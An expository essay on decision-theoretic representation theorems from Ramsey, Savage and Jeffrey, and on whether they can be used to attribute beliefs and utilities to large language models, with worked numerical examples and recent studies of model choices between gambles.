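# Attributing beliefs and utilities to language models with representation theorems

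## Credences, utilities and the choices of a language model

Decision theory describes an agent with two sets of numbers. Credences measure how strongly the agent believes various propositions, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and utilities measure how strongly it wants various outcomes. We can observe an agent's choices but not these numbers. Since the 1920s, philosophers, economists and statisticians have proved *representation theorems* that connect choices to credences and utilities. If an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, such a theorem guarantees that some credences and utilities would produce exactly those preferences, and it shows how many others would too. The classical theorems were developed with human agents in mind. Researchers now apply the same tools to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which increasingly make decisions on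 people's behalf.

In an experiment in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), several models chose hundreds of times between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the gamble on 99.2% of trials when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and on 2.6% when it was worth less. On the 572 trials where the two options were worth the same on average, GPT-5.2 gambled only 27.8% of the time. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini gambled on 53.6% of the trials where the gamble was worth less on average, which makes its choices much harder to interpret as the pursuit of any goal.

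GPT-5.2's record of choices looks orderly enough to interpret, but more than one interpretation fits. The model may prefer a certain fifty dollars to a chance of a hundred because it values the second fifty less than the first. Or it may value every dollar equally but treat winning the gamble as less likely than the prompt states. Any single choice has this ambiguity because it depends on both belief and desire. Someone who buys flood insurance, for example, may think a flood likely and mind it moderately, or think it unlikely and dread it.

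Economists know this problem well from studying human subjects. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a share of a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski works out the best offer for each combination of two possible utility functions and three possible sets of expectations about the responder. With $12 to divide, the best offers are as follows.

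| Proposer's expectation | Wants only their own payoff | Cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance climbs from 1/2 at $0 to 1 at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Chance of acceptance climbs from 0 at $0 to 1 at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Chance of acceptance climbs from 0 at $0 to 1 at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are entirely selfish.

### Preference and expected utility

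An agent has a *preference* when it holds one option to be at least as good as another. Some economists identify preferences with dispositions to choose, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. On that view, choices are evidence of preferences, but they can mislead when an agent chooses by mistake or misreads the options.

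The options that matter most here are *gambles*. The notation [A, P; B] stands for an option that yields outcome A if proposition P is true and outcome B if P is false. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by credence:

EU[A, P; B] = Cr(P) × U(A) + Cr(not-P) × U(B)

Here Cr is the agent's credence and U is its utility. The formula assumes that A and B already include anything about P that the agent cares about.

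The two readings of GPT-5.2's caution can be illustrated with a choice between a sure $50 and a gamble that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. If U($0) is 0 and U($100) is 1, an agent with a credence of 0.5 in heads has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for the gamble. If its utility for $50 is 0.6, because the first fifty dollars matter more to it than the next fifty, it takes the sure $50. A second agent values every dollar equally, so its U($50) is 0.5, but its credence in heads is only 0.4. Its expected utility for the gamble is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so it also takes the sure $50.

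Setting the utilities of $0 and $100 at 0 and 1 was a free choice, like setting the freezing point of water at 0 or 32 degrees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales describe the same traveller, because both place Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and only such ratios of differences are meaningful. No outcome therefore has a utility of zero in any absolute sense. An observer also can't conclude from preferences alone that one agent wants Cardiff more than another does, because the three cities may range from misery to bliss for one traveller and from bad to slightly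 less bad for another.

### Coherence and logical omniscience

A second choice can distinguish the two cautious agents. If each is offered the reverse gamble, which pays $100 on tails, the agent that values the first fifty dollars more than the second declines again. The agent with a credence of 0.4 in heads now gambles, because its credence in tails is 0.6, which is more than 0.5. Representation theorems generalise this method, using many choices to distinguish an agent's beliefs from its desires.

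However, the trick relies on the unstated premise that credences in heads and tails add up to 1. Suppose an agent values every dollar alike but has a credence of 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails. It declines both gambles, as the first agent does, so we cannot tell the two agents apart from these two choices.

Credences have *probabilistic coherence* if they obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, no credence is negative, a certain truth has credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The agent with credence 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails breaks these laws. If 40 cents is the agent's fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and likewise for a ticket on tails, a bettor can buy both from the agent for 80 cents and collect a dollar however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss in this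 way is a *Dutch book*. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026), which proposes using representation theorems to test and train language models, builds on the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are open to no Dutch book if and only if they are coherent.

Language models do break these laws. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 forecasting questions for each of 100 stock-days. On 48 of those stock-days, its answers allowed a profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked, while rounding could account for at most 0.005%. These answers are *stated probabilities*, the numbers a model gives when asked how likely something is. They may not match the credences that would explain the model's choices.

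*Logical omniscience* is the idealised ability to recognise every logical implication and equivalence. Someone lacks it if they are certain that a hall has 7 rows of 143 seats but only 60% confident that it has 1,001 seats. Their credences are also incoherent, because under the laws of probability a proposition is at least as probable as anything that implies it. Full coherence is therefore demanding, since it requires recognising every consequence, however remote. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a modest check of this kind, which tests whether a model gives an event the same probability under two different descriptions.

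### What a representation theorem contains

Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* divides the general form of a representation theorem into five parts. The *domain* is the set of options over which the agent has preferences, and the *axioms* are conditions on those preferences. The *decision rule* is the assumed way in which credences and utilities produce preferences, most often by maximising expected utility. The *restrictions* limit the credence and utility functions, which assign numbers to propositions or outcomes. A typical restriction is that credences be coherent. The *uniqueness condition* specifies how many pairs of functions fit. In a theorem of this form, if the agent's preferences over the domain obey the axioms, then some pair of credence and utility functions meeting the restrictions represents the agent as following the decision rule, and this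 pair is unique to the extent the uniqueness condition specifies.

The simplest theorem in the family uses no credences. It applies to any finite set of options and has two axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, and transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If an agent's preferences obey both axioms, the options can be ranked from worst to best and numbered so that the agent prefers whichever has the higher number. The numbers are far from unique, since any others in the same order work equally well, so they are useless for weighing risks. Suppose four outcomes have the values 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble is better. Raising the top value from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second gamble's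 average to 5, which makes it the better one.

Measuring strength of desire requires options that include gambles, and stronger axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used lotteries whose chances the agent already knows, and their theorem fixes utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. Frank Ramsey (1926) and Leonard Savage (1954) recovered both credences and utilities from preferences.

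Elliott stresses that even under a strong uniqueness condition, the functions are unique only relative to the decision rule and the restrictions. In the coin example, only an observer who requires coherent credences can rule out the agent with credence 0.4 in each side. Some standard of this kind still seems unavoidable because, as the computer scientist Bryan Wilder points out, any behaviour makes sense if one may attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the agent.

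In *Decision Theory*, Buchak distinguishes two uses of the theorems. The normative use concerns what an agent ought to prefer. In the interpretive use, we assume the agent is roughly rational and infer its beliefs and desires from its preferences. Attributing credences and utilities to a language model is an interpretive use. The two uses are still connected, because in the theorems that Andrews adapts, preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if suitable credence and utility functions exist. If a model's choices violate an axiom, then no permitted credences and utilities fit all of those choices under the theorem's decision rule.

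### How a language model produces a choice

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a score to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score s(i), its probability is

exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j and T is a setting known as the temperature. The system draws one token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If only the tokens "A" and "B" were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model would produce "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5.

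An experimenter can obtain a choice by describing some options and asking the model for the label of one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses questions like this: portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, portfolio B has 12% and 20%, reply with A or B only. The probability of the token "A" is then the model's tendency to pick A under that prompt, not a credence. A 73% chance of answering "A" is compatible with any degree of belief about how the portfolios will perform. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is sampled too, so two runs of the same prompt can reach different choices through different reasoning.

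Training and the prompt also shape the probabilities. After a model has learned to predict large amounts of text, developers adjust it again in *post-training* to make it follow instructions and behave as they want. Buchanan and Foster used such an adjustment to give an open model a risk attitude they had picked in advance, and its later choices closely matched that target. Even parts of the prompt that ought not to matter can have an effect. In the same experiments, moving an option to a different place in the menu could change the value the model attached to it, and so could adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one already there. A model's choice is thus always an output under a particular prompt. Theorists disagree about whether the preferences behind it, if there are any, belong to the network itself, to the network under that prompt or to a character it is playing.

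### Why attribution matters

One reason to attribute credences and utilities to a language model is to predict how it will answer questions it hasn't been asked yet. A belief and a goal together have implications for many questions, including new ones, which a list of past answers does not. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with 16 different prompts about each of several hundred cases, including patients who might need screening for kidney disease. They used a model's answers to some of the prompts to infer a single number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its answers to the other prompts. The predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable.

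The other reason has to do with goals. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that an AI system believing that a war has broken out is very different from it having war as a goal. This difference is crucial for safety, but someone who knows only that the system is representing a war cannot tell which is the case. Andrews notes that even a model that satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory could have a terrible utility function, and it would then pursue terrible ends consistently.

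Whether we can use representation theorems to attribute beliefs and utilities to language models therefore depends on two questions. Are the models' choices orderly enough, and stable enough from one prompt to the next, for any such theorem to apply? And where a theorem does apply, does it determine what the model believes and wants, or only narrow the possibilities?

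## How Ramsey and Savage derive beliefs and utilities from preferences

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability", an essay arguing that the laws of probability are a logic for partial belief. To make that case he had to explain what a degree of belief is. He proposed that it is a causal property of the belief, roughly the extent to which someone is prepared to act on it. He thought it could not be the strength of a feeling, because people believe most strongly the things they take for granted, and they have hardly any feelings about those.

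Ramsey thought that offering people bets for money was a sound but inexact way to measure how strongly they believe something. A second fifty dollars may matter less than the first, some people enjoy or dislike betting for its own sake, and the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion. He therefore replaced dollars with a scale of utility built from the same person's preferences. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, stresses that Ramsey assumed people roughly maximise expected utility and did not try to prove it. Ramsey showed how to measure their beliefs and desires on that assumption, which he compared to Newtonian mechanics, a theory that is false but still useful.

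### Ramsey's method

Preferences between gambles depend on both credences and utilities, so Ramsey first looked for gambles in which the credences cancel out. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between [A, P; B] and [B, P; A], so that swapping the prizes makes no difference to it. If Cr(P) is p and Cr(not-P) is 1 − p, then

p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(B) = p × U(B) + (1 − p) × U(A)

This simplifies to (2p − 1) × (U(A) − U(B)) = 0. Since U(A) and U(B) differ, p must be 0.5. An agent that thought P more likely than not would prefer the gamble that gives the better prize if P is true. The calculation assumes that the two credences add to 1, so Ramsey's method would attribute a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails to an agent that is only 40% confident in each.

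Once we have a proposition H with even odds, we can use it to compare differences in utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between [A, H; D] and [B, H; C]. Each outcome has a weight of 0.5, so U(A) + U(D) = U(B) + U(C), and therefore U(A) − U(B) = U(C) − U(D). This means the agent prefers A to B exactly as strongly as it prefers C to D. If B and C are the same outcome, its utility is halfway between those of A and D.

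Suppose a woman ranks four ways of spending an evening, from best to worst, as a concert, dinner out, a film and housework. A stranger in another city has tossed a coin. She is indifferent between a gamble that gives her the concert if the coin landed heads and housework if it didn't, and a gamble with those prizes swapped, so her credence in heads is 0.5. If we set U(concert) = 1 and U(housework) = 0, three more indifferences give the utilities of dinner out and the film, and her credence in P, the proposition that last night's football match had at least one goal.

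| She is indifferent between | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The film and [concert, heads; housework] | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | U(film) = 0.5 |
| Dinner and [concert, heads; film] | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 | U(dinner) = 0.75 |
| Dinner and [concert, P; housework] | (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) | Cr(P) = 0.75 |

The last row uses a rearrangement of the expected utility formula:

Cr(P) = (U[A, P; B] − U(B)) / (U(A) − U(B))

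She values the gamble on the match as much as dinner, and dinner's utility is three quarters of the way from housework's to the concert's, so her credence in P is three quarters. The choice of utility scale doesn't affect this, because the formula is a ratio of utility differences.

Ramsey also had to assume that her credence is the same whichever prizes we use to measure it. If the consolation prize is the film instead of housework, [concert, P; film] should have a utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, which is halfway between dinner and the concert. If she says this gamble is only as good as dinner, the formula gives a credence of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 rather than 0.75, so no single credence explains both of her answers.

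Ramsey also needed axioms to ensure that differences in utility behave like differences between numbers. The agent must rank all outcomes and gambles, and its ranking must be transitive. Its comparisons of differences in utility must be transitive too. Replacing one even-odds proposition with another must not change its preferences. No outcome may be infinitely better than another. Finally, there must be an outcome halfway between any two that differ in value, so there must be infinitely many outcomes. Ramsey only sketched the proof that these conditions suffice. Bradley traces Ramsey's strategy to the mathematician Otto Hölder's theory of measurement, which specifies when we can represent quantities such as lengths by numbers. The resulting credences are unique, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

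Richard Jeffrey objected that Ramsey's method interferes with what it measures. An experimenter who offers someone sunshine if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails would have to convince them that he controls the weather, which would change many of their other beliefs. In Bradley's view, Ramsey can avoid this problem by asking people what they would prefer if such gambles were genuine. This gives up the aim of relying only on observed behaviour, because people must reflect on their preferences and report them. But they don't have to introspect a number for the strength of a belief, which Ramsey thought nobody could do reliably. Asking a language model to choose between two imaginary portfolios is a similar method.

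### Ethically neutral propositions

The coin in the example was in another city for a reason. Suppose the prizes are a puppy and a kitten, and P is the proposition that puppies spread disease and kittens don't. Someone who receives a puppy if P is true receives a puppy that spreads disease. The value of the gamble [A, P; B] is therefore really

Cr(P) × U(A and P) + Cr(not-P) × U(B and not-P)

and indifference to a swap of prizes no longer shows that P has even odds. Ramsey's solution was to require an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the agent values any outcome. The term has nothing to do with morality. If H is ethically neutral, then A, "A and H" and "A and not-H" are equally good for every outcome A that leaves H open.

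Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, doubts that any such proposition exists. Even the proposition that a coin lands heads fails to be neutral if outcomes can be like this one: either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it lands tails and someone kicks me in the shins. This outcome leaves the result of the toss open, but adding "heads" makes it much better. A similar outcome can be constructed for any proposition that could be true or false. We can block this objection by allowing only highly specific outcomes as prizes, but Elliott replies that we still have no reason to expect an agent to have a neutral proposition with even odds, which Ramsey's entire construction requires.

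Others find the assumption easier to accept. Bradley concedes that perfectly neutral propositions may not exist, but thinks that some come close enough, such as the proposition that there is a dust storm on Mars. *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making* similarly observes that a suitable chance event should usually be easy to find, because most applications involve small, self-contained decisions.

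Elliott's own solution is to swap equally good prizes instead of identical ones. Each outcome now specifies whether H is true. Let A₁ and B₁ be outcomes in which the coin lands heads, and A₂ and B₂ outcomes in which it lands tails. The agent values A₁ and A₂ equally, values B₁ and B₂ equally, and prefers the A outcomes to the B outcomes. If the agent is indifferent between [A₁, H; B₂] and [B₁, H; A₂], the earlier calculation still applies and Cr(H) is 0.5.

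The agent no longer has to be indifferent to how the coin lands. Someone who is delighted whenever a coin lands heads might value a mediocre concert with heads as much as an excellent one with tails, and these two outcomes can serve as A₁ and A₂. Elliott assumes that for any two outcomes, there is an even-odds proposition H, an outcome as good as the first in which H is true, and an outcome as good as the second in which H is false. He admits that some outcomes may have no equally good outcome of this kind, which would leave some differences in utility undefined. Where his axioms hold, he gets the same uniqueness as Ramsey, although the credences need not obey the laws of probability.

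### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage developed a different method in a 1954 book. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains why statisticians needed one. Most introductory textbooks treat probability as a long-run frequency, and on that view a single event such as Donald Trump's re-election in 2024 has no probability. People bet on such events anyway and disagree about the odds, so there must be a kind of probability that applies to single events and can differ from person to person.

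Savage's theory uses three concepts. *States* are the ways the world might be, *outcomes* are the things that might happen to the agent, and an *act* assigns an outcome to every state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette and five wasted eggs |
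| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette and an extra saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette and an extra saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette and a wasted egg | Five-egg omelette |

The first axiom requires preferences over acts to be complete and transitive. The second, the *sure-thing principle*, requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them does not depend on what that outcome is. The third requires that if the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers to receive the better outcome in any event it considers possible, with the outcomes outside that event held fixed. The fourth requires that the size of the prize does not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. The fifth only excludes an agent that is indifferent between all acts.

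The sixth axiom requires that, whenever the agent prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into a finite number of events so improbable that changing the outcome of either act in any one of them, however drastically, would not reverse the preference. The axiom can hold only if there are infinitely many states. A seventh axiom extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

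Ramsey measured utilities first and used them to find credences, but Savage started with beliefs. He inferred which of two events an agent considers more probable from which one it would rather bet on. If an agent would rather bet on Brazil to win the next World Cup than on France, with the same prize for either bet, it considers a Brazilian victory more probable. Savage's fourth axiom ensures that raising the prize doesn't change which bet the agent prefers. The sure-thing principle ensures that the comparisons are consistent with each other. An agent that prefers the bet on Brazil must also prefer a bet on "Brazil or Spain" to a bet on "France or Spain", because both of these bets win if Spain does, and under the principle its preference can't depend on an outcome the bets share.

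These comparisons only rank events, but the sixth axiom lets us assign numbers to them. Suppose an agent considers the 1,000 tickets in a lottery equally likely to win. If it would rather bet on Brazil than on any 170 tickets, but would rather bet on any 171 tickets than on Brazil, then its credence that Brazil will win lies between 0.170 and 0.171. The axiom guarantees that we can divide the states as finely as we like, so we can narrow this range to a single number. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a shortcut for agents that accept the stated odds of a lottery. We find the chance of winning at which the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a bet on Brazil with the same prizes. If that chance is the same for all prizes, it is the agent's credence.

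Once we have the credences, every act is equivalent to a lottery with known chances, and preferences between lotteries determine the utilities. *Savage's subjective expected utility model* states that, with finitely many outcomes, preferences satisfy the first six axioms if and only if the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility under some probability function and utility function. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. This uniqueness depends on assuming that each outcome has the same utility in every state, which rules out *state-dependent utility*, such as enjoying a swim more on a hot day.

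Bradley finds Savage's axioms more useful than Ramsey's for showing that a rational person should maximise expected utility. Few people would accept Ramsey's axiom about differences in utility unless they already believed in expected utility, but Savage's sure-thing principle seems reasonable by itself. For measuring an actual agent's beliefs and desires, Bradley prefers Ramsey's approach, partly because it allows the value of an outcome to depend on the state.

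### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to violate the sure-thing principle. In Savage's presentation, a lottery has 100 equally likely tickets, and four gambles pay the following prizes.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
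| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they would rather have a certain $500,000 than take a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because a 10% chance of $2,500,000 seems better than an 11% chance of $500,000. But on tickets 12 to 100, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 2, and Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 4. On the first eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. Anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

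No utilities for money can explain the usual choices. If U($0) is 0, the preference for Gamble 1 requires

U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.89 × U($500,000)

or 0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000). The preference for Gamble 4 requires exactly the opposite. Giving the tickets unequal probabilities doesn't help, since the same two terms appear in both comparisons whatever their weights.

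Savage initially preferred Gambles 1 and 4. After setting out the prizes by ticket, he decided that his preference for Gamble 4 had been a mistake and switched to Gamble 3. His change of mind may be a good reason to keep the principle as a standard of rationality, but it doesn't help anyone trying to infer beliefs and desires from the choices people actually make. A defender of the principle might say that winning nothing after turning down a certain half million is worse than just winning nothing. If these are different outcomes, the usual choices are consistent with expected utility. However, an interpreter who can redescribe outcomes whenever a choice seems to break an axiom can make almost any behaviour fit the axioms. In the preface to a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) wrote that he would now supplement his axioms with less formal arguments, but that he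 still considered subjective probability the best approach available.

### Stated odds and news

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries with known chances has four axioms. The first two require preferences between lotteries to be complete and transitive. The third, *independence*, requires that if an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same third lottery in both cases, and likewise for any other percentage above zero. Independence is the counterpart for lotteries of the sure-thing principle for acts, and the Allais choices violate it. The fourth, *continuity*, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

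*Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) contrasts von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent, which knows how likely each outcome is, with Savage's, which chooses as if it had probabilities in mind. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem can therefore be used to derive an agent's utilities, but not its beliefs. Anyone who applies it to GPT-5.2's choices between gambles has to assume that the model believes the stated odds.

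Jeffrey, building on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, developed a theory without acts or gambles. In his theory, beliefs and desires both apply to propositions, and an agent prefers P to Q if it would rather learn that P is true than that Q is true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that the proposition is true. Suppose an applicant is waiting for a job offer that could come from Leeds or York, but not both. If she gets an offer, she thinks it is 75% likely to be from Leeds, which she values at 4, and 25% likely to be from York, which she values at 8. News of an offer is then worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

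In Jeffrey's theory, preferences can reveal beliefs because the value of "P or R", when P and R are incompatible, is the average of their values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose P and Q are equally good, and R is better than both and incompatible with either. If "P or R" is as good as "Q or R", then P and Q must be equally probable, since R raises the average by the same amount in each case. One axiom requires this test to give the same result for every suitable R. Another requires the value of "P or R" to lie between the values of P and R when these differ.

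The Jeffrey-Bolker theorem applies to propositions that we can always divide further. If preferences over them are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy these two axioms, then some probability function and some utility function represent them by Jeffrey's formula. This simpler framework gives weaker uniqueness, since different probability functions can often fit the same preferences.

### Idealisations in the classical theorems

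All of these theorems require *complete* preferences, and real agents may not have them. Someone who can't decide between two careers may still be undecided after one employer adds $100 to the salary. If she had been indifferent, the extra $100 would have made her prefer that job. If she is forced to choose, she will give an answer without having a preference, and the same could be true of a language model that has to reply "A" or "B".

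The theorems of Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey are also meant to represent an agent as having coherent credences, and so as recognizing every logical implication. Savage builds this recognition into his definition of an act, which is a list of the outcome that occurs in each state. Two descriptions that produce the same list are therefore the same act, even if the agent would need a long proof to see that they match. Elliott's version of Ramsey's theorem allows many incoherent credences, but it still requires some logical insight. If an outcome implies P, the agent must value that outcome exactly as much as the same outcome with P explicitly added.

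The theorems differ in how much of an agent's behaviour must fit expected utility. Savage requires every act to fit, so his theorem does not apply to someone who makes even one pair of the usual Allais choices. Elliott requires it only for gambles with two possible prizes. Gamble 2 has three, so his theorem does not restrict its value, and a person who makes the usual Allais choices can still satisfy his axioms. According to *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, this narrow scope makes Ramsey's approach inadequate as a general theory of decision but not as a theory of measurement, which needs only enough preferences to determine the agent's probabilities and utilities.

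Lastly, the theorems require a very rich set of options. Ramsey's agent has to compare whole possible worlds, which no one could describe or imagine. For each outcome, Savage needs an act that produces it in every state. In the omelette example, one such act would yield a six-egg omelette even from five good eggs and a rotten one. Nobody can perform this act, so no observer can see anyone choose it.

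Elliott argues that some of this richness serves only to make the numbers precise. If no evening out were exactly as good as the gamble on the football match, but the woman ranked the gamble above the film and below dinner, her credence in a goal would be between 0.5 and 0.75. Adding an outcome between the film and dinner would narrow the range. Ramsey did not insist on precision either. He left out the full mathematics because it would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

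## Whether being representable as having beliefs is having them

An agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser with certain credences and utilities would, but it doesn't follow that the agent has them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that we could represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one.

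Someone who uses a theorem to attribute beliefs and desires could mean one of three things. For example, GPT-5.2 usually chose a sure amount of money over a gamble with the same average payoff. The weakest claim is that a utility function that flattens as the sums grow usefully summarizes these choices. A stronger claim is that the model really values each extra dollar less than the one before, and that its choices are evidence of this. The strongest claim is that choosing this way is part of what it is to value each extra dollar less.

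In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder is content to call the probability function in Savage's theorem the agent's belief. He thinks talking about beliefs is productive when they help us infer what an agent will do next.

Elliott finds the claim about evidence fairly uncontroversial, as long as the strength of the evidence isn't exaggerated. He is more interested in whether preferences help to constitute credences and utilities. One reason to think so is that preferences seem more basic, since someone can have preferences that no utilities could fit, such as preferring P to Q, Q to R and R to P. But Elliott doubts that preferences alone are enough, because credences also respond to perception and reasoning. Someone who sees rain through the window normally becomes more confident that it is raining, and an account that mentions only her preferences leaves this out.

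### From a theorem to an attribution

Elliott sets out the premises that would take us from a representation theorem to a conclusion about what an agent believes and wants. The labels in the first column are added here.

| Premise | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Under certain conditions, the agent's preferences obey the theorem's axioms | Empirical |
| Theorem | If so, exactly one pair of credence and utility functions of the required form represents the agent as following the decision rule | Mathematical |
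| Rule | Under those conditions, the agent really follows that decision rule | Empirical |
| Form | Under those conditions, the agent's credences and utilities really have the required form | Empirical |
| Idealisation | The credences and utilities the agent would have under those conditions are close to the ones it actually has | Empirical |

The argument also needs the trivial premise that we can represent an agent as following any rule that it really follows. If the agent follows the rule, its real credences and utilities are one way of representing it. The theorem allows only one representation of the required form, apart from the choice of a utility scale. So the agent's real credences and utilities are the ones in the theorem, unless they lack the required form. The form premise rules that out, and the idealisation premise extends the result to the actual agent. If a theorem has a weaker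 uniqueness condition, as Jeffrey's does, the argument shows only that the agent's credences and utilities lie within a set.

Anyone who makes the usual Allais choices does not satisfy the axioms premise for Savage's theorem, and the agent with a credence of 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails does not satisfy the form premise for Ramsey's theorem.

Meacham and Weisberg illustrate a failure of the rule premise with Sherlock Holmes. Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him his old credences and utilities, because it depends only on his preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who calls this state of mind impossible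 is adding an assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem does not supply.

The idealisation premise lets us imagine the agent in better circumstances, provided that this would not significantly change its credences or utilities. Elliott's examples include supposing that a person is sober and under no time pressure. But if we want to learn how much someone dislikes flying, it would not help to suppose that she has lost her fear of it.

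Elliott then describes the ideal theorem. It would apply to agents in their actual circumstances, or at least in ordinary ones. All properly functioning agents would satisfy its axioms over the relevant set of options and would plausibly follow its decision rule. Its restrictions on credences and utilities would be so slight that an accurate description of any such agent would plausibly meet them. Its uniqueness condition would also be strong enough to be interesting.

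According to Elliott, no existing theorem meets all four conditions. Some restrictions are harmless conventions, such as measuring credences from 0 to 1 rather than from 0 to 100, but others are substantial. To state someone's preferences in Savage's framework, we first have to decide which propositions count as states and which as outcomes. In doing so, we assume something about how she sees the choice, including which acts she thinks are available and which facts she thinks her choice can't affect.

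### Zynda's rival representation

Under the theorem premise, the pair of functions is unique only for a given decision rule and a given form of credence. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argues in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that preferences which fit expected utility theory also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, provided we change the decision rule too.

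His construction starts with an ordinary credence function Cr and defines a new function b:

b(P) = 9 × Cr(P) + 1

This function, b, runs from 1 for an impossibility to 10 for a certain truth. The woman in the earlier example had a credence of 0.75 that last night's football match had a goal. On this scale, she believes this to degree 7.75 and its negation to degree 3.25. These add up to 11, more than the 10 that a certain truth gets, so b is not a probability function even if we divide all its values by 10.

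The new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by b and then subtracts the utility once:

Value[A, P; B] = (b(P) × U(A) − U(A)) + (b(not-P) × U(B) − U(B))

The woman was indifferent between dinner, with a utility of 0.75, and a gamble that gave her the concert if there was a goal and housework if there wasn't. Under the new rule, the gamble is worth (7.75 × 1 − 1) + (3.25 × 0 − 0) = 6.75. Dinner is certain, so its value is 10 × 0.75 − 0.75, which is also 6.75. Since (9 × Cr(P) + 1) × U(A) − U(A) equals 9 × Cr(P) × U(A), the new rule always gives nine times the expected utility, so it ranks all options in the same order as expected utility does.

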